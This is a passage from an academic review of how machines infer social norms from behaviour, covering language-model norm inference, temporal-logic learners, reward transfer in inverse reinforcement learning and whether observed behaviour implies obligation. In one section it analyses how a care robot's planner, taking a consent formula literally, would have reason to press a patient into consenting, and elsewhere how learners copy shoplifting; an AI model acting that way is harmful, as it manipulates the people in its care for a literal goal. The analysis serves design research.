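A choice between two answers only shows that someone thought one was better. In AlpacaEval, the principle of choosing the answer with a numbered list matched the preferred answer in 73 per cent of the comparisons where it applied, but an answer in ordinary paragraphs doesn't break a norm.

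Results about choices therefore give only limited support to claims about conduct. They show that a language model can propose readable rules and that testing those rules against records removes many bad ones, but not that the model can separate a norm from a goal or infer a prohibition from the absence of an action.

NormGym tests this more directly, because its models have to state the hidden norm in English as they watch and take part. Li and colleagues used another language model to judge whether each statement was correct. The stronger models improved quickly over the first 50 of the 200 steps and then mostly stopped improving. They learned most from their own violations, less from seeing others violate the norm, and almost nothing from seeing others comply.

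In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol stated the rule that nobody may move within six squares of someone from another group. Other agents made 173 such moves without penalty, but the model revised its rule only after it was penalized for one of its own moves. A formal learner that assumed every violation would be penalized would have rejected the rule after the first of the 173 moves.

Li and colleagues then trained a small model to choose permitted actions and judge whether other agents' actions were permitted. Its success rate on norms it had not trained on rose from 0 to 13.7 per cent, but it still learned almost nothing from how others behaved.

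Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, looked at whether models confuse norms with personal habits. A newcomer discusses exam questions with two other agents, who share their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages follow a hidden norm about writing, such as replacing "because" with "brimble". Otherwise they reply "No response." Remembering earlier discussions was not enough for the newcomer to learn these norms, so Wynn and colleagues added a second language model that edits the newcomer's messages to fit the norm. In some versions, this second model writes the norm down first.

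When the other agents also had habits of their own, the editing model often copied those too. In one example the norm was to include a certain symbol, but the written rule also required a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". Wynn and colleagues then limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long habits, such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying them would leave less room for the rest of the message. In most cases, compliance and accuracy on the exam questions both fell steeply because the newcomer ran out of words.

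Li and colleagues found less confusion of this kind. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. The model still followed six of the eight norms perfectly, and never named the habit as the norm. The test was small and used only norms that the model had already mastered. But the habits in *Reading the Room* should have been easier to rule out, since they belonged to individual agents, and agents without a given habit still got answers. The two experiments also used different models and kinds of behaviour, so it is unclear which difference explains the results.

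### Rules from action records and video

Language models can also extract rules from records of what software agents did. *RIMRULE* (2026) starts from failed attempts to use software tools, each paired with a correct attempt. It generates candidate rules from each failure, then removes redundant ones using minimum description length, a criterion that favours compact explanations. The rules are meant to help an agent use tools better, so they are closer to practical tips than to norms.

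*ATLAS* (2026) combines a language model with the older, formal approach. The language model sorts the raw records into a small set of actions and observations, and an automata-learning algorithm builds a formal model from these. The resulting model can still be exact, but it only describes what agents do and doesn't identify which parts of that behaviour are required.

Work on video has mostly tested whether models recognise norms. For *VideoNorms* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 labelled 15-second clips from eight American and Chinese television shows with the type of norm involved, whether the characters kept or broke it, and the evidence. Three annotators with a relevant cultural background then corrected each answer. The scenes are scripted, and Gemini may have learned the norms before the test. *EgoNormia* (2025) tests models with 1,853 multiple-choice questions about videos filmed from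 a participant's point of view. The best model scored 54 per cent in early 2025, compared with 92 per cent for people. These scores are old for this field, and they measure how often the appropriate action was chosen, which a model can do without inferring a new norm from the footage.

### Norms that developers write down

Developers of language models can also start from written norms and train a model to follow them. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write principles, and a language model judges answers against them to provide training feedback. Tong Mu and colleagues at OpenAI described rule-based rewards in 2024. In this method, people write propositions about an answer, such as "contains an apology", and a weighted sum of these contributes to the reward. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a method like theirs could generate such propositions from data.

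Developers also train models on people's choices, a method that Wojtowicz and colleagues describe as the predominant approach to aligning frontier AI. The method infers standards from recorded judgements without producing a written statement of them.

A written specification removes the need to guess which of several lists of principles produced the data. But a model still has to interpret the principles and settle conflicts between them, and Clifford and colleagues point out that constitutions used in training can be as ambiguous as inferred ones. They propose using inferred principles to audit choices before training on them. For example, if a developer has specified concise answers but the inferred principles favour long ones, the developer can correct the data before training.

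Findeis, Clifford, Li, Wynn and their colleagues report research experiments, and none trained a deployed model on norms inferred from behaviour. Their results do not show whether any developer does so.

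## Whether people can read, check and correct a learned norm

Kasenberg and colleagues count interpretability among the main advantages of explicit norms, but people may be able to read a norm without being able to check or correct it. A list of English principles is easy to read, for example, but it is hard to know how a model will apply it. A formula has an exact meaning, but that only helps people who can understand the formula.

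A customer can read the ShopWorld rule G ((outside ∧ holding) → paid) if she can put it into English. She can use it to predict the robot's behaviour if she can tell what a robot that obeys it might do, including unwelcome things the rule permits. She can correct it if she can rewrite it to mean what she wants. The robot can also cite the rule as a reason when she asks why it went back to the till.

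### The accountability argument

Arnold and colleagues argued in 2017 that a machine acting among people must be able to explain its actions, and that such explanations draw on intentions, reasons, norms and counterfactuals (what the agent would have done in other circumstances). A system that has only inferred preferences from behaviour has none of these in a form that it can report or that others can change, so they concluded that it needs explicit norms.

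Their example is a robot standing in line. When someone asks what it is doing, it might describe what it has learned about standing in line, say that it wants a ticket, or explain how a line works. In their view, tracking people's preferences does not enable a system to give these different answers.

A reward function explains a robot's intentions and reasons rather well. If having a ticket is worth 10 and the planner has chosen to queue for one, the robot can report both facts. The rule G (joined → (inQueue U served)) explains neither, because it doesn't mention tickets.

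The formula has the advantage for norms. A reward function that deducts 5 for leaving the queue doesn't show whether leaving breaks a rule or just wastes time. With the formula, the robot can name the rule and the step at which leaving would have broken it. But the robot can't tell from the formula whether other people expect anyone to follow the rule, so it needs more information to fully explain how a queue works.

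Neither learned norms nor learned rewards have a clear advantage in answering counterfactual questions. Both kinds of system can answer "what would you have done if the queue had been longer?" by changing the state and planning again. Explaining why one rejected option was worse than another is harder. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) warns that rewards learned from behaviour may only separate the best behaviour from the rest, and misjudge the rest. A learned formula has a similar weakness if the demonstrators never broke the rule, because the recordings then contain no violations to test the formula on.

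So the argument supports giving a machine explicit norms as well as goals, and this is what Arnold and colleagues proposed.

A rule cited to explain an action also has to be the real reason for it. The Tufts planners meet this condition because they compute each action from the formula. In an agent trained with penalties derived from a formula, such as the Pac-Man player, a neural network chooses the moves and may have learned something slightly different from the formula. Citing the formula would then explain how the agent was trained, but perhaps not why it made a particular move.

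### How well people understand formulas

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked for papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret temporal-logic specifications. They found 25, none of which had tested the claim on anyone but its authors. They then tested 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw capture-the-flag maps and specifications in signal temporal logic that limited how the blue team could move. They had to judge whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some of these plans would lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

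On average, participants got 45 per cent of the 30 questions right, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing among three answers. They were usually right when the specification guaranteed a win and usually wrong when it allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. That would be a problem when checking learned norms, because a rule that is too weak looks fine until someone thinks of the bad behaviour it permits, such as an air conditioner that never comes on.

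People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were as confident when wrong as when right. Participants preferred the specification in indented English over symbols or a decision tree, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to help people by making them work through examples. Some of their 55 participants had to draw routes that satisfied the specification before they answered, and some of these also got automatic feedback on whether their routes were correct. Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, with no significant difference between these groups and a control group that drew nothing. The improvement on 45 per cent is smaller than it looks, because there were now only two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The feedback group's score may also be too low, because Hurley and colleagues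 marked an answer wrong whenever a participant gave up on drawing a route and guessed.

Both experiments tested a demanding kind of prediction, because participants had to consider every plan that a specification allowed. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) instead tested reading and writing, with students on a logic course and 29 researchers who already knew some LTL. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later gave similar questions to other groups, including people at a symposium on temporal logic and beginners whose only preparation was a textbook. The table shows the share of wrong answers. The groups answered different sets of questions, so comparisons between tasks are more reliable than comparisons between groups.

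| Task | Logic students | Researchers | Symposium group | Beginners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a formula into English | 23–24% | 15% | 20% | 48% |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 34% | 66% |

Every group found writing harder than reading. Correcting a learned norm by hand requires writing, which even specialists get wrong about a third of the time.

A better interface may help. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic used a tool called ASQ-IT to ask questions, in a version of LTL for finite sequences, about an agent's behaviour, and most understood the results. Asking about behaviour is easier than working out everything a rule permits, though, so this finding is compatible with the results on capture the flag.

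### Checking a rule case by case

People are better at judging whether a single sequence of events satisfies a formula. When Greenman and colleagues tested this, the symposium group was wrong 8 per cent of the time and the beginners 27 per cent.

Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, present a method that needs only judgements about sequences. It starts with an English sentence and several candidate formulas, some of which contain common mistakes. A program finds sequences on which two candidates disagree, and asks the person which sequences fit the sentence. Suppose the sentence is "the red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first", and one candidate is

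red ∧ F (G ¬red)

This formula accepts a sequence in which the light is on for the first two steps and then stays off. The person only has to reject that sequence and never needs to see the formula. In a study, people who knew essentially no LTL made a median of 8 judgements with three candidates and 13 with nine.

Roy and Huang's learner also uses queries about sequences on which its formulas disagree, so the same approach could work for learned norms. A person could then correct a norm without being able to read it, but her answers can only select among the candidate formulas. If the right formula is missing, her answers may rule out every candidate, which would reveal the problem, or a wrong formula may survive because none of the questions exposed its error.

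### What the words in a rule stand for

A short rule about "consentGiven" is only as clear as the detector that decides when consent has been given. If the care robot's speech recogniser treats "I suppose so" as consent, someone could read and understand the rule without knowing that the robot will accept that answer.

The formula can also make a detector's mistakes last longer, because the robot keeps acting on the last signal. In the 2018 experiment, a signal arrived in 20 per cent of steps, so a robot that wrongly detects consent after a withdrawal gives unwanted care for an average of five steps before the next real signal.

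Kasenberg and colleagues accept that their method needs someone to supply suitable propositions, which may not be realistic. They reply that IRL also tends to need a set of features. Some IRL methods learn features from raw sensor data, and similar methods might find propositions for norm inference, but they concede this could make the system harder to interpret.

This reply shows that norm inference is no worse than IRL in this respect. It doesn't show that norms are easier to understand, because a reward function that penalised care without consent would depend on the same detector. But when a proposition or reward feature has a name, people can check its detector without knowing any logic. They can watch recordings, decide for themselves whether the patient consented, and compare their answers with the detector's. They can't do this for a proposition that a neural network has produced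 and nobody can name.

### Correcting a clause and correcting a number

If the shop starts giving some trinkets away, the learned rule G ((outside ∧ holding) → paid) will forbid a robot from leaving with a gift. Someone who can read the rule can change "paid" to "(paid ∨ gift)", which allows gifts and still forbids theft.

In the invented reward function for the same shop, being outside with an unpaid trinket scores −40, so the robot leaves gifts behind. If someone raises that score above 0, the score for leaving with nothing, the robot will take gifts, but it will also steal whenever it can't afford to pay. If they raise it above 30, the score for a bought trinket, the robot will prefer stealing to paying. No score makes the robot accept gifts without also making it steal, because the reward function scores gifts and stolen goods the same.

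The solution is to split the entry in two, with one number for gifts and another for theft, which is the same correction as adding "gift" to the formula. People need to be able to change the condition as well as the number. They can do this in a formula or a labelled table of rewards, but a reward network has no entry to split, so someone would have to retrain it on examples that include gifts.

People can introduce errors when they edit a formula. When Greenman and colleagues asked people to write formulas, the most common error was leaving out a G. Without its G, the corrected shop rule applies only to the first step, when the customer is still inside, so nobody can break it. *Right or Wrong* (2024) also found that novices writing software models often wrote temporal logic properties that were too permissive.

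People can also correct a system by telling it a rule. Arnold and colleagues point out that an IRL agent that watches shoplifters will learn to shoplift. A norm learner that watches only shoplifters won't learn the rule about paying either, but someone who reads its list of norms can see that the rule is missing and add it. They could perhaps do this in English, since existing methods can translate some spoken instructions into temporal logic.

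### When a planner takes a formula literally

A formula that gives the right behaviour in one environment can still have unintended consequences. The care robot's consent formula uses "until" (U) twice, and each time the second part has to come true eventually. The formula therefore requires more than the rule Kasenberg and colleagues give in English, that the robot should give care if and only if the last signal was consent.

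Suppose the patient withdraws consent and never gives it again. The robot correctly leaves them alone, but the formula is false because it requires the patient to consent again. A planner that could talk to the patient would therefore have a reason to press them to consent. Once they did, it would have a reason to make them withdraw, because the formula also requires every consent to end in a withdrawal.

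None of this affected the 2018 experiment, in which both signals kept arriving at random whatever the robot did. Replacing U with "weak until" (W) fixes the problem, because W also allows the first part to continue forever. A reward for acting on the latest signal at each step doesn't have this problem, since it doesn't require another signal to arrive.

A reader could easily miss the difference between U and W. In *Little Tricky Logic*, half of one group of 57 students and 9 of another group of 11 misread U as W when translating formulas into English. Two of the researchers made the same mistake.

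### Rewards that people can read

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that learned rewards are generally not linked to specific human values. Their method starts with a list of named values. It learns a separate reward function for each value, and the weight each agent gives that value, from demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories. The total reward is a weighted sum, as in MORAL, but here each term belongs to a named value. The related method for whole societies also sorts people into groups with similar priorities and learns one set of weights for each group.

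If a group of drivers gave safety a weight of 0.7 and speed 0.3, anyone could see which mattered more to them, and could change the weights. These weights are much easier to inspect than a single reward network. But the weight on safety is only as clear as the learned function that scores actions for safety, just as the consent rule is only as clear as its detector. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people in a society nearly agree on what each value means, and give medicine as an example of a field where they do. Without such agreement, two people could both choose 0.7 for safety and expect quite different driving.

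The study by Wojtowicz and colleagues provides some evidence that people can correct rewards of this kind, since participants' corrections improved the predictions. This result is more encouraging than those on temporal logic, but the task was also easier. Someone correcting a weight on privacy only has to know how much privacy matters to her, whereas participants in the capture-the-flag experiment had to work out everything a specification allowed.

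## Whether a learned norm carries over to new situations

Kasenberg and colleagues list generalisability among the advantages of explicit norms but neither define nor test it. A situation can be new in at least four ways. A robot that has learned to pay before leaving might face a new layout, such as a shop with the till somewhere else. It might face new dynamics in the same shop, where the same actions have different effects because someone has locked a door or polished the floor. It might have a new goal, such as restocking the shelves instead of buying something. Or it might face a new kind of situation that the rule's vocabulary doesn't quite fit, such as a website, which has no "outside".

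*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) defines when a learned reward function transfers to new dynamics. The function is ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, under every member of the set, the best policy for the learned reward scores within ε of the best possible score on the demonstrator's true reward. The definition adapts easily to norms. A planner works out how to satisfy the learned formula in the new environment, and the score is the extra violation cost under the demonstrator's true norm.

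### Two rewards that agree until a wall moves

Many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Andrew Ng and colleagues described one large family of them in 1999, known as potential-based shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and change the reward to

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory, the amount each step adds for its next state cancels with the amount the following step subtracts, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent's actions don't affect this term, so the best policy is the same under r̂ and r, and no recording of optimal behaviour can be used to distinguish them.

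Suppose a 2 × 2 grid has the start at the bottom left and the goal at the top right. Entering the goal earns 10 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. A wall blocks the way right from the start, so the demonstrator goes up and then right. An optimal agent can expect a return of 9 from the start and 10 from either cell next to the goal. Using these values as Φ (with 0 for the goal) gives a reward function in which each of the demonstrator's moves earns 0 and pushing against the wall at the start earns −0.9. A learner stores these numbers by state and action. Someone then moves the wall to block the way up instead.

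| Wall | What the agent does | Total true reward | Total learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| to the right of the start | goes up, then right | 9 | 0 |
| to the right of the start | keeps pushing right | 0 | −9 |
| above the start | keeps pushing up | 0 | 0 |
| above the start | goes right, then up | 9 | −0.9 |

Both functions lead to the same route until the wall moves. After that, an agent using the learned function pushes against the new wall for ever, because the function still gives no penalty for going up from the start.

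Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this kind of failure to rewards that depend on the dynamics they were learned in. Here the stored numbers depend on where the wall used to be. If the learner had instead kept the shaping formula, which includes the next state s′, pushing against the new wall would lose 0.9 a step and the detour would lose nothing.

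Letting rewards depend on the next state creates another problem. While the wall was on the right, moving right from the start never led to the bottom-right cell, so a learner can give that transition a reward of −100 and still fit every recording. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this. If an action's effects differ between the old and new environments, a reward function can give that action any expected reward in the new environment and still perfectly fit unlimited data from the old one.

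### When a learned reward does transfer

One remedy is to let the reward depend only on the current state. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward has this form, then under a condition on how the states connect, a learned reward of the same form leads to optimal behaviour under any dynamics. They tested this in a simulated maze where the agent had to go left round a wall during training and right afterwards. Only their method with state-only rewards reached the goal consistently. The alternatives had learned to favour the old path, which was now blocked. In a second test, they disabled and shrank two legs of a four-legged robot that had to move forwards. With the state-only reward, the robot learned a new way to crawl and scored 130, compared with 316 for an agent trained on the true reward and −59 for one that reused the old policy.

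Defining the reward on states alone helps it transfer to new situations, but only if the states already include everything the norm is about. This restriction is why IRL failed in the care robot experiment.

The other remedy is to watch the demonstrator in more than one environment. On the 2 × 2 grid, one recording made after the wall moved would rule out the shaped reward, because the demonstrator goes right at the start, whereas that reward favours pushing up. Earlier work showed that two environments can be enough to recover the reward up to a constant, so that it transfers to any dynamics. The two environments must differ enough that only a constant shaping term fits both.

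Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour found that this condition is too weak when the learner has only recordings and doesn't know the demonstrator's exact policy. In their example, the demonstrator wants to be in state 1 rather than state 0, but its actions don't affect where it goes in one environment and barely affect it in the other. The learner can therefore tell very little from its behaviour, and could conclude that it wants to be in state 0. This reversed reward would fit the first environment exactly and the second nearly as well. In a third environment, where actions do matter, an agent with the reversed reward tends to leave state 1 when it could have stayed. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different two environments are, not just whether they differ. They guarantee that the learned reward transfers to any dynamics if the two environments are different enough, and to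 small changes in the dynamics if the learner has seen only one environment.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose where to watch. It first takes each available environment in turn, then asks for demonstrations in whichever one should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In one test, the learner could choose among ten randomly generated environments that all differed from one another to a similar degree. After 100 demonstrations, Villin and colleagues tried the learned rewards under 1,000 new sets of dynamics and recorded the worst loss:

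| How the learner used its 100 demonstrations | Worst loss |
|---|---|
| IRL in a single environment | 0.182 |
| Copying the policy from a single environment | 0.151 |
| IRL in all ten environments in turn | 0.032 |
| IRL in environments chosen after a first pass | 0.029 |

A reward learned in one environment transferred slightly worse than a plain copy of the demonstrator's policy, although transfer is the usual reason for learning a reward. Most of the improvement came from using varied environments. Choosing the environments carefully mattered more when some were nearly redundant and others unusual.

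In another test, the environments were mazes with three goals of different value, and the learner often selected mazes in which every goal was walled off. A demonstrator that can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the other locations. Villin and colleagues also prove that some error can remain however many demonstrations the learner sees. This can happen when part of the reward matters in a new environment but none of the available environments reveals it.

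A learner that has seen only one environment can still pick one reward function by making an assumption. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) fix in advance the average reward in each state under some reference policy. They then estimate the old reward and the best behaviour in the new environment together, which makes the result less sensitive to errors in the reward estimate. This reduces errors that come from limited data, but the assumption still has to be right, because the recorded behaviour would fit a different assumption equally well.

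### Two rules that agree until the till moves

Formulas are also ambiguous. Suppose that in the shop where the learner watches thirty customers, the till is to the left of shelf three. Every customer picks up a trinket, turns left at shelf three, pays and leaves. Two rules fit all thirty recordings:

- G ((outside ∧ holding) → paid), anyone outside with the trinket has paid for it
- G (atShelfThree → X turnedLeft), anyone at shelf three turns left next

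In a second shop, the till is on the right. A robot with the first rule can plan a new route to it. A robot with only the second rule turns left at shelf three and may then walk out without paying. This is the same mistake as pushing against the wall, because the learner has stored a route that made sense only because of where the till was in the first shop.

A preference for short formulas doesn't prevent this, because the rule about turning has five symbols and the rule about paying has six, if they are counted as the Tufts group did. The method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues makes the problem worse, because it favours rules that the demonstrators follow more often than chance would predict. If a shopper acting at random would turn left at shelf three a third of the time and pay before leaving half of the time, the method makes the rule about turning 1.5³⁰, or about 190,000, times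 as probable as the rule about paying.

The vocabulary has more influence. A learner with no propositions for shelves or turns can't express the wrong rule. But whoever leaves them out assumes that norms in shops don't depend on position, and the learner then can't discover that customers must keep out of the staff area.

Knowing the customers' goal also helps. If the learner knows that customers want to be outside with a trinket as soon as possible, it needs a rule to explain why they stop at the till, and the rule about paying does so. It doesn't need a separate rule for the left turn, which is the quickest way to the till. Constraint inference can therefore favour the right rule using the same thirty recordings that mislead a learner that doesn't know the goal.

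Varied demonstrations help a learner choose between formulas, as they do between rewards. Suppose the learner also watches five customers in the second shop, who turn right and pay. The rule about turning now holds in 30 of 35 recordings, and the rule about paying holds in all 35. If the chance rates are the same in both shops, the rule about paying becomes about 38 times as probable as the rule about turning. With ten such customers instead of five, it becomes over 500,000 times as probable.

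Some rival rules are harder to eliminate because their terms are as abstract as those of the intended rule. One is G (outside → paid), which is shorter than the intended rule and fits all thirty customers because they all bought something. A customer who obeyed it could never leave a shop that had nothing she wanted. One recording of someone leaving empty-handed would rule it out. But if customers in the first shop can pay only at the till, and everyone who goes there pays, then no recording from that shop can distinguish "has paid" from "has been to the till". The two rules give different results in a shop where people pay by phone. There, the till rule would forbid an honest customer who hasn't been to the till to leave, but allow a thief who has walked past it to do so.

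### Keeping the norm and changing the goal

Explicit norms have a clearer advantage when only the goal changes. The rule about paying doesn't mention wanting a trinket, so a robot that restocks shelves can use it as it stands. A reward function learned from customers combines what they wanted with what they were avoiding. In the invented function for ShopWorld, being outside with an unpaid trinket scores −40. If a new errand adds 60 for bringing a trinket to someone waiting outside, a robot with no money gains 20 by stealing. (This is the danger of adding reward functions that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues described.)

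Some reward learners avoid the problem by separating goals from limits. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) splits what it learns into a task reward and a task-independent remainder, which it treats as a constraint and reuses when a robot handles new objects that move differently. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that IRL must represent safety explicitly for its rewards to transfer efficiently to new tasks. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) infers the constraints without knowing what the demonstrators wanted, and proves that its method guarantees safety where ordinary IRL cannot. The advantage therefore comes from the separation, which a designer can achieve without writing the limits as formulas.

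### Inferring a norm from a demonstrator that has none

In the 2018 experiment with reward-driven demonstrators, there was no norm to learn, yet an agent following the inferred norm often earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. Kasenberg and colleagues drew the reward for each cell of the 4 × 4 grid from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In each of the 50 trials, the demonstrator gave 30 demonstrations of 30 steps, and 20 per cent of its moves went the wrong way. As in 2017, the learner returned a list of formulas, and a planner followed each one for another 30 runs.

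Kasenberg and colleagues plot each formula's result as a separate point and give no average. A trial that produced several formulas therefore contributed several points, and someone who didn't know the rewards would have had no sure way to pick the best formula. The results were probably good because an agent in such a grid mostly heads for a valuable cell and tries to stay there, and the formula "always be in the top-left corner" describes this behaviour well.

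Kasenberg and colleagues interpret the result using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of predicting what an object will do. One can treat it as a collection of atoms (the physical stance), as something built for a purpose (the design stance), or as an agent with beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). The intentional stance can work even if the object has no beliefs or desires. For example, people can predict a chess program's moves by supposing that it wants to win. Kasenberg and colleagues argue that norm inference is a stance of this kind. The learner treats the demonstrator as having an aim that people can state and discuss, and some memory of the past. This may help the learner predict behaviour that comes from a reward function.

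However, IRL has the same support, because attributing a reward function to an agent is a way of attributing desires to it. Kasenberg and colleagues accept that a reward-maximiser could be said to desire reward, and base their argument on the explicit aim and the memory, neither of which the demonstrators in this experiment needed.

The intentional stance is most useful for predicting what an agent will do in new situations, but the experiment didn't test such predictions. The planner followed each inferred norm in the same grid and with the same rewards as in the demonstrations, so copying the demonstrator's moves might have worked just as well.

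A simple change to the grid would defeat the inferred norm. Suppose the top-left corner is worth 2, the bottom-right corner 1.9 and some other cell −2. The demonstrator goes to the top left, and the learner infers "always be in the top-left corner". If someone then walls off that corner, the demonstrator would go to the bottom right. A planner with the inferred norm would break it at every step wherever it went, so it would have no reason to prefer the bottom right to the cell worth −2. A reward learner might also fail to infer the value of the second-best corner, but the reward function it learns could at least include that information. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that a short formula can summarise a reward-maximiser's behaviour in a small grid well enough to reproduce it there.

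### Tests in new environments

The most direct test among the systems described so far involves constraints rather than formulas. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* applied a constraint learned from a simulated four-legged robot to two others. One was a simple point-shaped robot that earned reward for moving in a circle, so both the body and the goal were new. The other was the original robot with two legs disabled. Both performed as well as an expert under the transferred constraint. Two simpler methods also learned constraints that prevented violations, but agents that obeyed those constraints did worse at their tasks. A constraint can therefore fail to transfer by forbidding too much, which a count of violations would not show.

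The nearest equivalent for rules in English is testing principles on comparisons they weren't learned from. Clifford and colleagues found overfitting in such a test, even though the new comparisons were of the same kind as the old ones.

Baert and colleagues count transfer to similar environments among the benefits of writing norms as a logic program. The Tower of Hanoi shows why this is plausible. A ban on putting a larger disk on a smaller one still applies when the puzzle has seven disks, while a list of forbidden moves for three disks leaves out every move involving the other four. The learner can express the general ban only because someone gave it a way to compare disk sizes.

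In the Tufts experiments of 2017 and 2018, the learner always acted in the environment where it had watched the demonstrator, so they provide no evidence of transfer. Scheutz and Little did not test transfer in 2025 either, and they warn that duties tied to particular positions may not carry over to supermarkets with other layouts. The more general obligations from their second algorithm, such as having paid at some point, could apply in any shop. Scheutz and Little suggest letting the learner watch people in several supermarkets and form rules that cover all of them.

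Applying a learned norm in another supermarket would require changes to the second algorithm, which uses coordinates to find the places that shopping trips have in common. The coordinates of the till in one supermarket might be those of a lettuce shelf in another. The learner would have to recognise both tills by what people do there, such as paying.

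## Whether behaviour shows what ought to be done

A learner that could recognise the till in any supermarket would know that people pay there. It would still need a reason to think that they have to. Getting from the first fact to the second takes four steps:

1. Whenever a certain situation arises, people act in a certain way.
2. They do so because of a rule, not just because it suits them.
3. Members of the community expect one another to follow the rule.
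4. The learner ought to follow it too.

### From regularity to obligation

Recordings are a poor guide to rules about rare events. If an emergency with its own rule happens on one shopping trip in 10,000, thirty recordings have a 0.3 per cent chance of including one, and even 10,000 recordings have a 37 per cent chance of missing it. *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (Arnold and Scheutz, 2023) gives the example of a distracted pedestrian in the path of a truck. A bystander should push her out of the way, but a robot that has only seen people avoid pushing one another has no reason to push her. Arnold and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that people have norms partly so that nobody has to try everything, since no agent should find out by experiment that it must not stab people.

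Even when a regularity is real, there may be no rule behind it. Arnold and Scheutz argue that an action everyone takes may be a duty or just the most rewarding option, and an action nobody takes may be forbidden or just pointless. If someone takes an action, it may be permitted, or she may have broken a rule and gone unpunished. They conclude that behaviour alone doesn't let a learner distinguish these cases. That is too strong if the learner knows what people want, because a detour they would rather avoid then needs some explanation. But the explanation may be habit rather than a rule, as when a commuter still walks the long way round a building site months after the builders left.

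Behaviour driven by fear can also look like a norm. Suppose every shopkeeper in a street pays the same man on Fridays, and anyone who stops has his windows broken. A record of these events would show a regular payment and a punishment for stopping. But the shopkeepers don't expect these payments of one another, and would be glad if somebody refused. To recognise extortion, the learner would have to track who punishes and how everyone else reacts.

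More evidence can show what people do and what they demand, but no observation can establish the last step, which is what they ought to do. A community can demand something cruel, and a learner that understands the community perfectly will then have learned a cruel norm. Coggins and Steinert objected in 2023 that norm-compliant robots could help preserve outdated or oppressive norms. Arnold and Scheutz reply that people often rely on some norms to change others, and that a robot among people can hardly ignore norms altogether. Both points are reasonable, but neither helps the robot decide which norms to keep.

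### Learning from shoplifters

In ShopWorld, buying the trinket is worth 30 to the shopper, and stealing it is worth 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught. If staff catch one thief in twenty, stealing is worth 55, so thirty shoppers who maximise reward will all steal. A system that applies IRL to them will learn to shoplift too, but Arnold and colleagues admit that the problem comes from learning morality by observation and is not specific to IRL.

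A norm learner may do even worse with the same recordings. If half of all shoppers who acted at random would pay before leaving, the method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues supports "never pay" after thirty thefts as strongly as it supports "pay before you leave" after thirty purchases. It infers from the thefts that payment is forbidden, rather than that theft is profitable, as the reward learner does. In another shop, where staff catch four thieves in ten, stealing is worth only 20. A reward learner that had recovered the shoppers' actual rewards would buy the trinket there, while the norm learner would still not pay. The norm learner's advantage is that anyone who reads "never pay" can see the mistake.

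Constraint inference starts from the shoppers' known rewards, which already predict theft, so it would infer no rule. This is the right conclusion from these recordings, but a robot with the same rewards and no rule will steal.

A customer's honesty is evidence of a norm only when she would gain by stealing. If staff catch one thief in twenty, a customer who pays gives up 25, so self-interest doesn't explain her choice. If they catch four in ten, she is better off paying, and her honesty isn't evidence of a norm. If she wrongly believes that they catch four in ten, she pays out of fear, but a learner without information about her beliefs will infer that she is following a norm.

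Many shops have some customers who pay and some who don't. If 24 of 30 pay, the method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues makes "pay before you leave" about 325 times as probable as no rule. If only 6 of 30 pay, it makes "leave without paying" about 325 times as probable as no rule. The result depends on what most customers do and leaves out the views of the shopkeeper, who has the best reason to object.

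### The purpose behind a rule

Even the right rule can lead to the wrong behaviour if the learner doesn't know what the rule is for. Arnold and Scheutz use the "spirit" of a norm to mean the criteria, often unstated, for following it when circumstances change. They describe a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that stopped in a curb cut (the ramp between the pavement and the road) when the light was about to change. A person using a wheelchair was on the crossing and could not get past it. The robot's behaviour satisfies a rule such as

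G (¬walkSignal → ¬crossing)

That rule is meant to keep people safe on the road, but the robot obeyed it in a way that left someone stuck there.

People also follow rules literally and miss their purpose. A shopper may bring twelve giant cases of bottles to the "12 items or less" till. Someone told to stop talking after repeatedly interrupting a discussion may stay silent even when invited to speak. Arnold and Scheutz note that others usually respond by rolling their eyes or losing trust, rather than with the usual punishments. A learner that relies on sanctions therefore gets a weaker signal in the cases where the rule needs refining.

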